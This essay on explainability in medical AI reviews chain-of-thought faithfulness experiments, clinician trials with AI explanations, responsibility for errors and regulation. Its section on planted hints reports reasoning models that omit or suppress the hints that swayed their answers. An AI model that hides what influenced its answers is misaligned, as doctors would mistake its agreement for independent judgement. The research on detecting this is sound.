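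Writing the reasoning before the answer does not guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues say that for it to be faithful, changing a step should be able to change the conclusion, and the conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning, not on something the text leaves out. They also say the text should disclose every factor critical to the answer, and its steps should follow from one another. The text need not list every internal calculation, because Barez and colleagues accept Fleisher's argument that an idealised account can give understanding.

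They also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning reflecting the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, although that sample is too small for a precise estimate.

### Hints that change the answer

A common way to test written reasoning is to plant a hint in the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download or rent:

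1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each with four options.
2. It answered every question again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, once for each of six kinds of hint.
3. If the answer switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged depending on the hint.

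The measure is

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The five hints that consisted of added text changed the answer about a third of the time, in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. (The sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. It rarely worked, and these figures exclude it.)

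| Text added to the question | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag marks this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently better. The rate also depends on the test and on how acknowledgements are judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier rate, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A cruder method, which counted any mention of the professor's opinion as an acknowledgement, gave a rate of 97.3% for that hint instead of 53.9%. The reasoning evidently often mentioned the professor without presenting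 the professor's view as the reason for the answer.

Barez and colleagues relay a warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful a model's explanations are. An explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the steps the model did write may also have contributed to its answer.

Even so, an omission can matter in a clinic. Suppose a doctor gives a language model a referral letter that ends with "probably a pulled muscle", and the model agrees, citing the patient's tenderness and movement. If the letter swayed the answer and the reasoning leaves that out, the doctor will mistake the model's agreement for an independent second opinion. In Young's experiment, the reasoning was least likely to mention this sort of influence, from an expert's opinion or an earlier answer.

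Clinicians may also see only part of the reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that many products hide the chain of thought, have a smaller model summarise it, or show only labels such as "analysing". Young used a keyword search and found words connected with the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but a keyword search cannot distinguish suppression from brevity. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

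Models can give unfaithful reasoning even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions, such as giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and arguing differently for each. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Tests on medical questions

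*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on medical exam questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still reasoned about the acute illness and chose the same drug. They made many such edits, reversing a condition's severity, negating a finding or changing the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same.

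This figure, the paper's main evidence that medical reasoning is decorative, is weaker evidence than it appears, because a faithful account of a model's reasoning should not mention a detail the model overlooked. In the mountain sickness example, the text showed that the model was answering the wrong question, and an attentive doctor could have caught the error by reading it. Overlooking the edits was also often harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them.

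*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* provides stronger evidence by altering the reasoning itself. The researchers deleted steps or replaced decisive words, then let the model continue from the damaged text. Accuracy typically did not change, and it did not fall when the models answered without any reasoning. So for these questions, the models did not need the written reasoning to reach their answers. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers could not see the commercial models' reasoning text. Larger models may depend more on what they write when the cases are harder.

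*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether removing a medical fact that a model had cited in support of its answer changed the answer. It did for only 19.2% of the 156 symptoms tested and 31.8% of the 170 anatomical findings. These rates probably understate how often the models used the facts. A doctor who diagnoses a heart attack from chest pain, an electrocardiogram and a blood test would usually keep the diagnosis if any one of them were missing, though all three contributed. The paper's advice to treat such explanations as "hypotheses about reasoning rather than evidence of reasoning" still holds.

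Reading an explanation carefully cannot test that hypothesis. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a rationale can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer. Testing whether it did requires an intervention, such as deleting one step at a time and rerunning the model. A doctor can judge whether the rationale is medically correct, but doesn't have the time to run such a test during a consultation, and usually doesn't have the means.

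### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Written reasoning might help doctors even if it is sometimes unfaithful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases in their own words, from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

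| | Diagnosis alone | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Right advice followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows reflect whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

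Step-by-step reasoning produced the only significant improvement over no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points, but the true advantage could be negligible (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience (P = 0.081).

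Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. That is plausible when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw the list followed its wrong first suggestions most of the time. It does not fit the comparison with a diagnosis alone, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it. The gain seems to have come from accepting more of the right advice, as in the heat map experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning even followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%), so they were evidently not treating flaws in the reasoning as a reason to reject the diagnosis.

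Asking GPT-4 to reason first changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without. One more right answer could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, which would be much of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. But the reasoning had no significant effect in a stricter comparison, limited to cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in every format or incorrect in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone and 95.8% with the ranked list.

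Judging from the published percentages, only about eight cases qualified for this comparison, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The comparison also excluded cases in which the AI's support made more difference. A cleaner experiment would give every radiologist the same diagnosis and show the reasoning to only half of them.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, which dates from 2023. If a model's reasoning mainly makes doctors accept right advice, that reasoning becomes more valuable as models become more accurate. But access to a model that can explain itself does not ensure that doctors benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

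### Persuasive prose and cognitive deference

The skin disease experiments by Xu and colleagues compared prose with other types of explanation. An image classifier made each prediction and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then explained it, so this was the older kind of post-hoc explanation. The members of the public judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The classifier was right about ten of them. The table shows the change in the participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the classifier's prediction.

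| What they saw | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prose from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Prose explanations had the largest effect, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the classifier was wrong, so they made people defer more without making them better at spotting mistakes. On these figures, prose explanations improve overall accuracy if the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

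GPT-4V rarely invented features of the skin. More often, it interpreted ambiguous criteria to support the classifier's prediction. For one harmless mole that the classifier had labelled melanoma, it wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Unlike a dermatologist, most members of the public could not have judged how much that asymmetry mattered.

Experienced primary care physicians benefited from the AI whether or not it was right, although according to MIT IMES, prose explanations raised their accuracy less than any other type. Their task was much harder than the public's because they had to name the disease themselves, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice can't lower such a low accuracy by much, so the physicians' greater resistance to it is limited evidence that they see through persuasive explanations. *Augmentation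 or erosion?* also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

Lack and colleagues offer an account of why prose persuades. They call the result cognitive deference, which means handing over a judgement to a system, and not just a chore such as remembering a dose. Their argument has three steps:

1. A chain of thought resembles human deliberation, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", so readers come to think of the system as something that reasons.
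2. This makes the system look like a candidate for taking over a judgement, but does not by itself give anyone a reason to hand one over. People think of their friends as reasoning beings and still would not ask most of them to calculate a drug dose.
3. The reason comes from a belief that the system is more accurate or knowledgeable than they are. Its conclusion can then replace their own weighing of the evidence when it should only add to it.

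Deference in this sense rests on a belief about who knows better, whereas automation bias can result from haste alone. Lack and colleagues think deference can be reasonable if the user understands what the system can and cannot do, but they worry that fluent reasoning leads people to assume that a system that succeeds at one task is competent at others.

Lack and colleagues report no experiment, and they concede that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. The available evidence is mixed. Members of the public deferred more to prose, but the radiologists followed GPT-4's mistakes no more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. Lack and colleagues still recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This would remove some misleading explanations, but also any facts in them that a doctor could have used to catch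 an error.

### Facts that a doctor can check

The best argument for written explanations is that they can state facts a doctor can check. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, yet it can help a doctor verify the diagnosis. If it cites a potassium level of 6.8 and a drug known to raise potassium, she can look up the level in the patient's record and the side effect in a reference book. Both facts bear on the diagnosis however the model arrived at it. A heat map contains no such statements about the patient for her to check.

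Checking a model's reasons is useful only if bad diagnoses tend to come with bad reasons. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored 3,033 pairs of diagnoses and written reasons from ten models and found that the two scores never differed by three points or more. A model could still pick a diagnosis by pattern and then write reasons to suit it, so this result does not establish the paper's conclusion that the models were not merely matching superficial patterns. The link between diagnoses and reasons is useful to a doctor whatever its cause. However, the scores compared the models' reasons with those of an expert panel, which a doctor on the ward does not have.

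Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when physicians check a language model's sources themselves, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources for its answers. The 46 participants, nearly all qualified dermatologists or other physicians working in dermatology, answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No participant saw the system's answers without the sources, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain was due to the sources.

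Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. When most of them found at least one supporting source, the system was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But these rates imply that most of the physicians found a supporting source for 11 of the system's 24 wrong answers.

Physicians were more likely to accept the system's answer, right or wrong, when a source seemed to support it. When they had started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Among physicians who had started with a wrong answer, 34.0% switched to the system's right one without apparent support and 76.9% with it. These comparisons are not randomised, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Overall,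 the system led to 110 corrections and 23 new errors.

Chanda and colleagues required physicians to assess the sources, which people seldom do unprompted. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a source to check it. A doctor in a hurry may likewise see that an explanation has a citation and not check it.

A doctor who checks every fact in an explanation can learn whether those facts support the diagnosis, but not whether the model used them to reach it. Barez and colleagues warn that useful but unfaithful explanations could mask systematic bias. Suppose a language model diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients over 80, as one of the models in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did. It could cite a real cough and fever each time and never mention age. Each explanation might pass a doctor's check, and the hospital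 would discover the bias only by comparing the model's diagnoses across many patients.

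## Justifying a decision and tracing responsibility for an error

When a medical error harms a patient, the family, the hospital and sometimes a court want to know what went wrong and who is responsible. Many people expected explanations to help by letting investigators retrace an AI system's steps. Babic and colleagues accept that this generally works for interpretable models but deny that it works for post-hoc explanations. A post-hoc explanation only approximates the function that drove the decision, so an investigator may follow steps the model never took. Modern systems also rely on several components, each of which may be a black box, so an investigator may have to combine several partial explanations. Babic and colleagues conclude that these explanations can obscure the source of a mistake.

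### An inquiry into a missed pneumonia

Suppose a 62-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever. The hospital's software runs three black-box models. The first turns the ambulance crew's notes into a list of symptoms. The second reads her chest X-ray and returns a pneumonia probability of 0.08. The third combines both results with her laboratory values and puts her risk of becoming seriously ill at 3%. The doctor sends her home. Two days later she returns with sepsis, and a radiologist finds pneumonia in the lower right lung on the original X-ray.

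An investigator obtains explanations of all three outputs. A SHAP chart for the third model shows that the low pneumonia probability reduced her risk score the most, so he correctly turns to the X-ray model. That model's Grad-CAM heat map is red over the lower right lung. He concludes that the network detected the disease but gave it too little weight, and he asks the manufacturer to lower the threshold for an alert. But Grad-CAM shows only what raised the score, so it cannot explain why the score was so low. A LIME chart also suggests that the first model overlooked the word "shivering". He spends a week investigating this before a second run of LIME gives a different result.

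In fact, the hospital had updated its portable X-ray machine a week before the woman's visit, and the machine now produces darker images than any in the network's training data. The investigator could have found this out without explanations. The hospital's records show that average pneumonia scores for that machine fell by half on the day of the update. If he brightened the woman's X-ray and ran the software again, the pneumonia probability would rise to 0.71 and her overall risk to 22%.

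Chaining the models makes this harder. If each of the three explanations had an independent 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Still, the SHAP chart did help. The investigator mistakenly treated the heat map as a finding rather than a lead. DeGrave and colleagues also used saliency maps to look for shortcuts in COVID-19 models, but they tested what the maps suggested by altering the images.

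Finding the cause does not establish who was responsible. The manufacturer may have failed to warn hospitals that the network was sensitive to brightness. The hospital may have failed to test the software after the update, and the doctor may have trusted a score over what she heard through her stethoscope. Assigning responsibility requires knowing what each was supposed to check, which no explanation of the model can show. But if the doctor saw the heat map before she sent the patient home, it is evidence about her decision even if it misrepresents the model. A hospital should therefore record what the screen displayed, the original inputs, and the version of each model.

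### Why a perfect explanation would not be a justification

Explaining an output means showing why the model produced it, while justifying it means showing why anyone should believe it or act on it. Suppose a hospital admits patients who score five points on a simple rule: two points for being over 65, two for rapid breathing and one for a fever. Anyone can see why a patient scored five, but determining whether such patients do better in hospital than at home requires data on earlier patients' outcomes. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares this to aspirin and statins, which doctors prescribed without understanding how they worked because trials had shown they were effective.

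Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that even a faithful explanation can lead a patient to a worse decision. They imagine a cancer patient, Hal, for whom an AI recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort, over chemotherapy. The explanation reveals that the model gave great weight to his playing badminton because of a pattern in its training data. Hal may reject the advice as absurd and choose chemotherapy. But palliative care was the better choice for him, since he loves food and would hate to spend his last months with nausea and mouth sores. A flawed process can still produce the right answer, so finding a flaw in the process does not show that the answer is wrong.

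The example shows that the explanation of a model's output can differ from the justification for acting on it. It gives less support to the further claim by Muralidharan and colleagues that how the model reached its output is irrelevant to Hal and that his doctor could withhold this information without being paternalistic, because they stipulate that a separate, sound argument for palliative care is available. Often a doctor has no such argument and relies on the model's track record. If she then learns that the model responds to badminton, she has a reason to doubt that the record will hold at her hospital, where badminton players may be a different sort of patient.

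Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations do not justify outputs, but point out that the same is true of explanations in general, so this is no reason to prefer an interpretable model to a black box with post-hoc explanations.

### What patients are owed

Muralidharan and colleagues assume that an AI is reliable about the medical facts and ask what else a patient can expect. In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, would choose chemotherapy. But an algorithm designed to maximize quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, recommends palliative care without giving reasons. Bob follows it because its recommendations have better average results than doctors' unaided judgement.

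They argue that a treatment decision should fit the patient's values, and that the patient should be able to understand why it does. A doctor who has known a patient for thirty years might correctly say, "Trust me, this is best for you," and the patient might have good reason to believe it, but the doctor would still be making a decision that belongs to the patient. Bob does much the same when he defers to the algorithm, because Alice cannot tell how it weighed time against comfort. Collecting all her preferences in advance would take an impossibly long questionnaire, and her answers might change the next day.

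The proposed remedy, called Justifiable AI, is a second program that writes possible arguments for the first program's recommendation. These arguments need not reflect how the first program reached its recommendation. For Alice, the argument might be that chemotherapy would add only six months of life, with moderate discomfort. Bob could check the medical facts, and Alice could reply that she wants the extra six months.

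Justifiable AI would deliberately produce post-hoc rationales, but it would avoid the charge of ersatz understanding as long as nobody presented them as explanations of how the model reached its output. So far it is only a proposal. In the experiments with language models described earlier, prose explanations made members of the public more likely to accept wrong predictions. A program that produces arguments only for the recommended treatment will also produce them for bad recommendations, so it would be safer for it to give arguments for each option.

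Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, draws a different conclusion from the same ideal of shared decisions. In his example, an opaque AI recommends removing both of a breast cancer patient's breasts. Telling her that the AI is accurate does not seem enough, so he argues that her doctor needs an explanation of the output. Holm is right that she needs more, but she mainly needs to know why this operation is likely to work better than a smaller one, and a chart of which inputs affected the score would not show this.

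In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025; a different Holm) list questions a patient might reasonably ask about a diagnosis. They include which alternatives the doctor considered, why she followed the AI's advice, how good the AI is, and whether its developers have a conflict of interest. A patient might also say that a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis. Ploug and Holm argue that current methods mostly show which inputs a system uses in general, and do not explain why it chose one diagnosis over another for this patient. That criticism does not apply to LIME and counterfactual explanations, which do concern individual patients. But a method that describes only the model could not answer most of the questions on the list.

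### When changing the stated reason changes nothing

Post-hoc explanations often fail to report a model's actual reasons, which may not matter if a justification need not report them. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that it does matter, because people use reasons to decide what to do next. If they change something that did not drive the decision, the decision may stay the same.

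In one hypothetical example, a law school uses a neural network to admit students based on their college grades and admission test scores. The school explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary between acceptance and rejection. For average applicants, the line and the boundary almost coincide. But an applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4. She could work for a year to raise her average from 2.8 to 3.1 and be rejected again.

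The same thing can happen between doctors. Suppose a doctor withholds an antibiotic because the patient is allergic to it, but tells the night doctor that the patient's kidneys are too weak. Either reason would justify withholding the drug. But because the night doctor was told only about the kidneys, they give the drug once the kidneys recover, and the patient has an allergic reaction.

Babic and Cohen also call post-hoc explanations insincere by design. In their example, a prisoner asks a judge's clerk why he did not get parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of one as the reason. The clerk has found a pattern but does not know whether it influenced the judge. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the decisions equally well.

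The comparison is too harsh on LIME and SHAP. They run the model on altered inputs, but the clerk cannot ask the judge to decide the case again without the missing diploma. The law school example has a similar weakness. LIME would fit a new line for the applicant with a score of 175, as Babic and Cohen acknowledge. They reply that different applicants would then get different explanations, which would expose the school as insincere. But a curved boundary slopes differently in different places, so two local explanations can differ and both be right. They become misleading when the school presents one as a general rule, or when an applicant has to change so much that she leaves the region where her line is accurate.

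An accurate counterfactual explanation avoids part of the problem because it identifies a change that would have altered the output. But that change may no longer alter the output if the developers update the model or the patient's other values change in the meantime.

Hatherley and colleagues concede the central point in a note, using the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money, although his real worry is how the change would affect his own role. The lack of money is real and justifies the rejection, but finding the money would not change his mind. Hatherley and colleagues still maintain that post-hoc explanations can help users predict how a model's output will change with its input. But an explanation like the manager's would not help with that, however well it justified the output.

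Good individual justifications can also hide an unfair pattern. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, which he never mentions when the defendant is white. Each sentence looks defensible until someone compares it with the others. Babic and Cohen add that blame also depends on the actual reasons for a decision. If an explanation wrongly indicates that a kidney allocation system ranked a patient low because of gender, people will condemn the system for sexism it may not have, while its real faults go unexamined.

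### Evidence for the clinician's own decision

Hatherley and colleagues reply that even if an explanation cannot justify the model's output, it can give a clinician evidence to justify her own decision. They do not spell out how, but a heat map might, for example, draw a radiologist's attention to a small nodule she had missed. If she then sees the nodule herself and orders a scan, the nodule justifies the scan even if the network had responded to something else nearby.

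This works only if she can check what the explanation points to. When she cannot see anything in the red area, her only evidence that something is there is the model's output, and how far she can trust that depends on the model's track record. Hatherley and colleagues therefore recommend combining post-hoc explanations with information about reliability, training data and known weaknesses, and with what Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call institutional explanations.

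An institutional explanation gives clinicians reasons to rely on a system in their own practice. It covers who built the system and for what purpose, how clinicians took part in its design, how it performed in real use, where it is likely to fail and when its next audit is due. Theunissen and Browning compare these reasons to the ones patients have for trusting surgeons. A consent form reassures patients only because they already trust the training, licensing and peer oversight behind it. Likewise, they argue, accuracy scores and heat maps mean little to doctors who have no reason to trust the system's makers.

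In one of their examples, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was correct, because patients with asthma received faster and more intensive care, but doctors thought it was plainly wrong. A list of the most important inputs would have named asthma and left them just as puzzled. They needed to know that the predictions held only if each patient got the usual care for someone with their history. Otherwise, a doctor might see the low predicted risk and send a patient with asthma home, even though the risk was low only because such patients normally stay in hospital. But someone first has to notice the odd prediction about asthma, and a post-hoc explanation could help with that.

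Testing in real use matters for similar reasons. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred images. In clinics, many images were blurred or dark, and the system often could not read them. A system can also become less reliable over time. Theunissen and Browning think that at the start of the pandemic, hospitals had some excuse for using an untested program to predict which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate. They think hospitals had much less excuse eight months later, because the virus, the patients and doctors' knowledge had changed.

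An institutional explanation would have been more useful than a heat map in the missed pneumonia case. If the manufacturer had stated the range of brightness it tested, the hospital would have had a reason to check the software after the update. An institutional explanation would also answer several of the questions on Ploug and Holm's list. Theunissen and Browning describe a woman whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy because an AI predicted that this would lower the chance of her cancer returning. The doctors could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it predicted best or when it had last been evaluated.

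Institutional explanations depend on companies being candid about their products' weaknesses, and they describe groups of patients. They can show that a model is reliable for women in their sixties, but not that it has made an error about one of them. Once a clinician knows the model's record and has examined the patient, a post-hoc explanation mainly adds suggestions about where to look.

### Do critics hold AI to a double standard?

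Doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either. Hatherley and colleagues note that experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their conclusions, and that people rely on them anyway. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) develops this into a general objection to demands for transparent AI. People often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A credit checker, for example, may favour a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later cite a more respectable reason.

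Zerilli and colleagues still favour a legal right to an explanation. They think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give each other, usually a few sentences about the decisive factors, and need not describe the system's internal workings. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects an explanation merely because it does not reproduce the model's calculation, but it does not show that a heat map is as useful as a doctor's reasons, or that a model's opacity and a doctor's are equally dangerous.

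Babic and Cohen reply that we excuse judges from reporting their true motives because judges cannot reliably know them, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. They argue that algorithms can meet the higher standard of reporting their true reasons, so we should hold them to it. But only interpretable models can meet it. The reply is therefore a reason to use such a model where one performs well enough, but a weak argument where only a black box does.

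An inquiry can question a doctor, which it can't do with software. She can say whether she listened to the patient's chest, and investigators can check her answer against records and colleagues' accounts. But her explanation of why she sent the patient home may be a rationalisation, and nobody can test it by putting her back in the same situation without her memory of the outcome. A black box can be easier to investigate in this respect, because investigators can recreate the original situation almost exactly by rerunning the model on the same inputs, provided the hospital has kept both.

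A doctor can lose her licence or be sued, which gives her a reason to be careful, whatever explanation she gives afterwards. A model can't be penalised. The company and the hospital can be, but each can blame the other or the doctor, as in the missed pneumonia case. So patients' willingness to accept doctors' imperfect explanations rests partly on safeguards that medical AI may lack.

Doctors' errors also vary from one doctor to the next. Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of pneumonias, and a second radiologist independently misses 10%. Together they miss only 1%. A model that misses 10% still misses 10% when run twice on the same X-rays, and every hospital that uses it misses the same kinds of cases. Real doctors are not fully independent, since they learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases difficult. A single correction can fix a software error everywhere, but until someone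 notices the error, it can harm many more patients than one doctor's recurring mistake.

Hill makes a related reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He grants that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that human opacity is safer because it is stable and much the same in everyone. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different goals, so their hidden processes can fail in ways no one expects. His argument is compatible with the point about varied errors because it concerns the kinds of mistake people make, and two doctors can make familiar mistakes about different patients. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied responded to the letter that marks the left side of the X-ray. A radiologist who cannot say why a shadow looks like COVID-19 is still very unlikely to be responding to that letter.

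Other philosophers have replied that people need an explanation of a machine's design when it malfunctions, even if ordinary reasons are enough when it works. The missed pneumonia supports their view. A doctor might give "the lungs looked clear" as a reason, but an investigator who accepted that reason from the software would not have discovered that the images were too dark.

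## What to require of medical AI: explanations, trials or interpretable models

Regulators and hospitals have to decide what a manufacturer must show before doctors use its product. In 2021, critics of post-hoc explanations wanted this to be evidence of performance. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users operate it, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. The FDA usually asked for much less at the time. Most AI devices had reached the US market through a route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a trial. Ghassemi and colleagues also called for rigorous validation on data from both the hospitals where a model was developed and elsewhere.

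### What testing can show without an explanation

In external validation, researchers run a model on records from other hospitals and compare its outputs with the known diagnoses. In a clinical trial, some clinicians use the model and others do not, and researchers compare what happens to their patients. A model that detects 95 of 100 pneumonias would do well in external validation but could still make no difference in a trial, if the doctors would have found the same 95 anyway or if they dismissed its alerts.

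Testing can also uncover bias in a model whose reasoning researchers cannot see. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, describe how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered that an algorithm applied to millions of Americans every year was biased against Black patients. The algorithm was proprietary, so they worked from large, detailed datasets. Yoon and colleagues think access to the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work appreciably easier, which is plausible, but the case shows that researchers can find bias without it.

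Babic and colleagues would also let users change the inputs and see the resulting outputs. They take as their example a decision aid for parents whose baby may be born at the limit of viability. A neonatologist and the parents use it together to see how uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. Babic and colleagues expect this kind of interaction to build trust better than explanations do, and they cite evidence that people who can interact with an algorithm become more willing to accept its predictions. But people can become more willing to accept predictions without relying on them appropriately, so this proposal faces the same objection as explanations that merely persuade.

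Ghassemi has since co-written, with many others, a broader version of the proposal, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Qualified experts in each field would test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, following protocols that their scientific community agrees on. A system that passed would earn a certificate. Developers would still have tools for studying a model's internals, but without the claim that these tools explain anything about the world.

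### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors already use many treatments that nobody can explain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, gives the example of lithium, which has been used to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though how it works is still uncertain. London argues that medicine accepts such treatments because good evidence shows that they work, and that it would be inconsistent to reject a black-box model backed by the same kind of evidence.

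He goes further and argues that insisting on understandable models can lead to deaths. If a hospital chooses the less accurate of two models because it is simpler, more patients will get a wrong diagnosis. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some other benefit makes up for these errors. In *Believing in black boxes*, McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021) make the milder claim that explainability is valuable only as a means to other ends, such as performance and trust, and that researchers should put their effort into better empirical tests.

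Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe. They rely on the FDA's approval and on the experts who continue to scrutinise the drug, which Babic and colleagues think is a perfectly good reason to use it. By their analogy, doctors could rely on a medical AI system in the same way, provided that somebody had actually scrutinised it.

Patients may agree. In two citizens' juries, where lay people hear evidence before giving a view, members were less inclined to favour explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

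### Where a model differs from a drug

The most serious objection to the analogy with drugs is that a machine-learning model's trial results may not carry over to other places. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that people often assume a drug will work in ordinary practice as it did in a trial if the trial included all the relevant groups of patients. A machine-learning model can fail even in another hospital in the same city if that hospital labels its data differently, treats different patients or uses another camera.

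A change of patients can make a model's alerts much less reliable, even if the model works exactly as before. Suppose a model flags 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and clears 90% of those without it. The table shows its alerts per 1,000 X-rays in two places.

| | Emergency department, 20% have pneumonia | Screening clinic, 2% have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
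| Share of alerts that are correct | 69% | 16% |

A doctor who moved from the emergency department to the clinic and went on trusting the alerts would be wrong most of the time.

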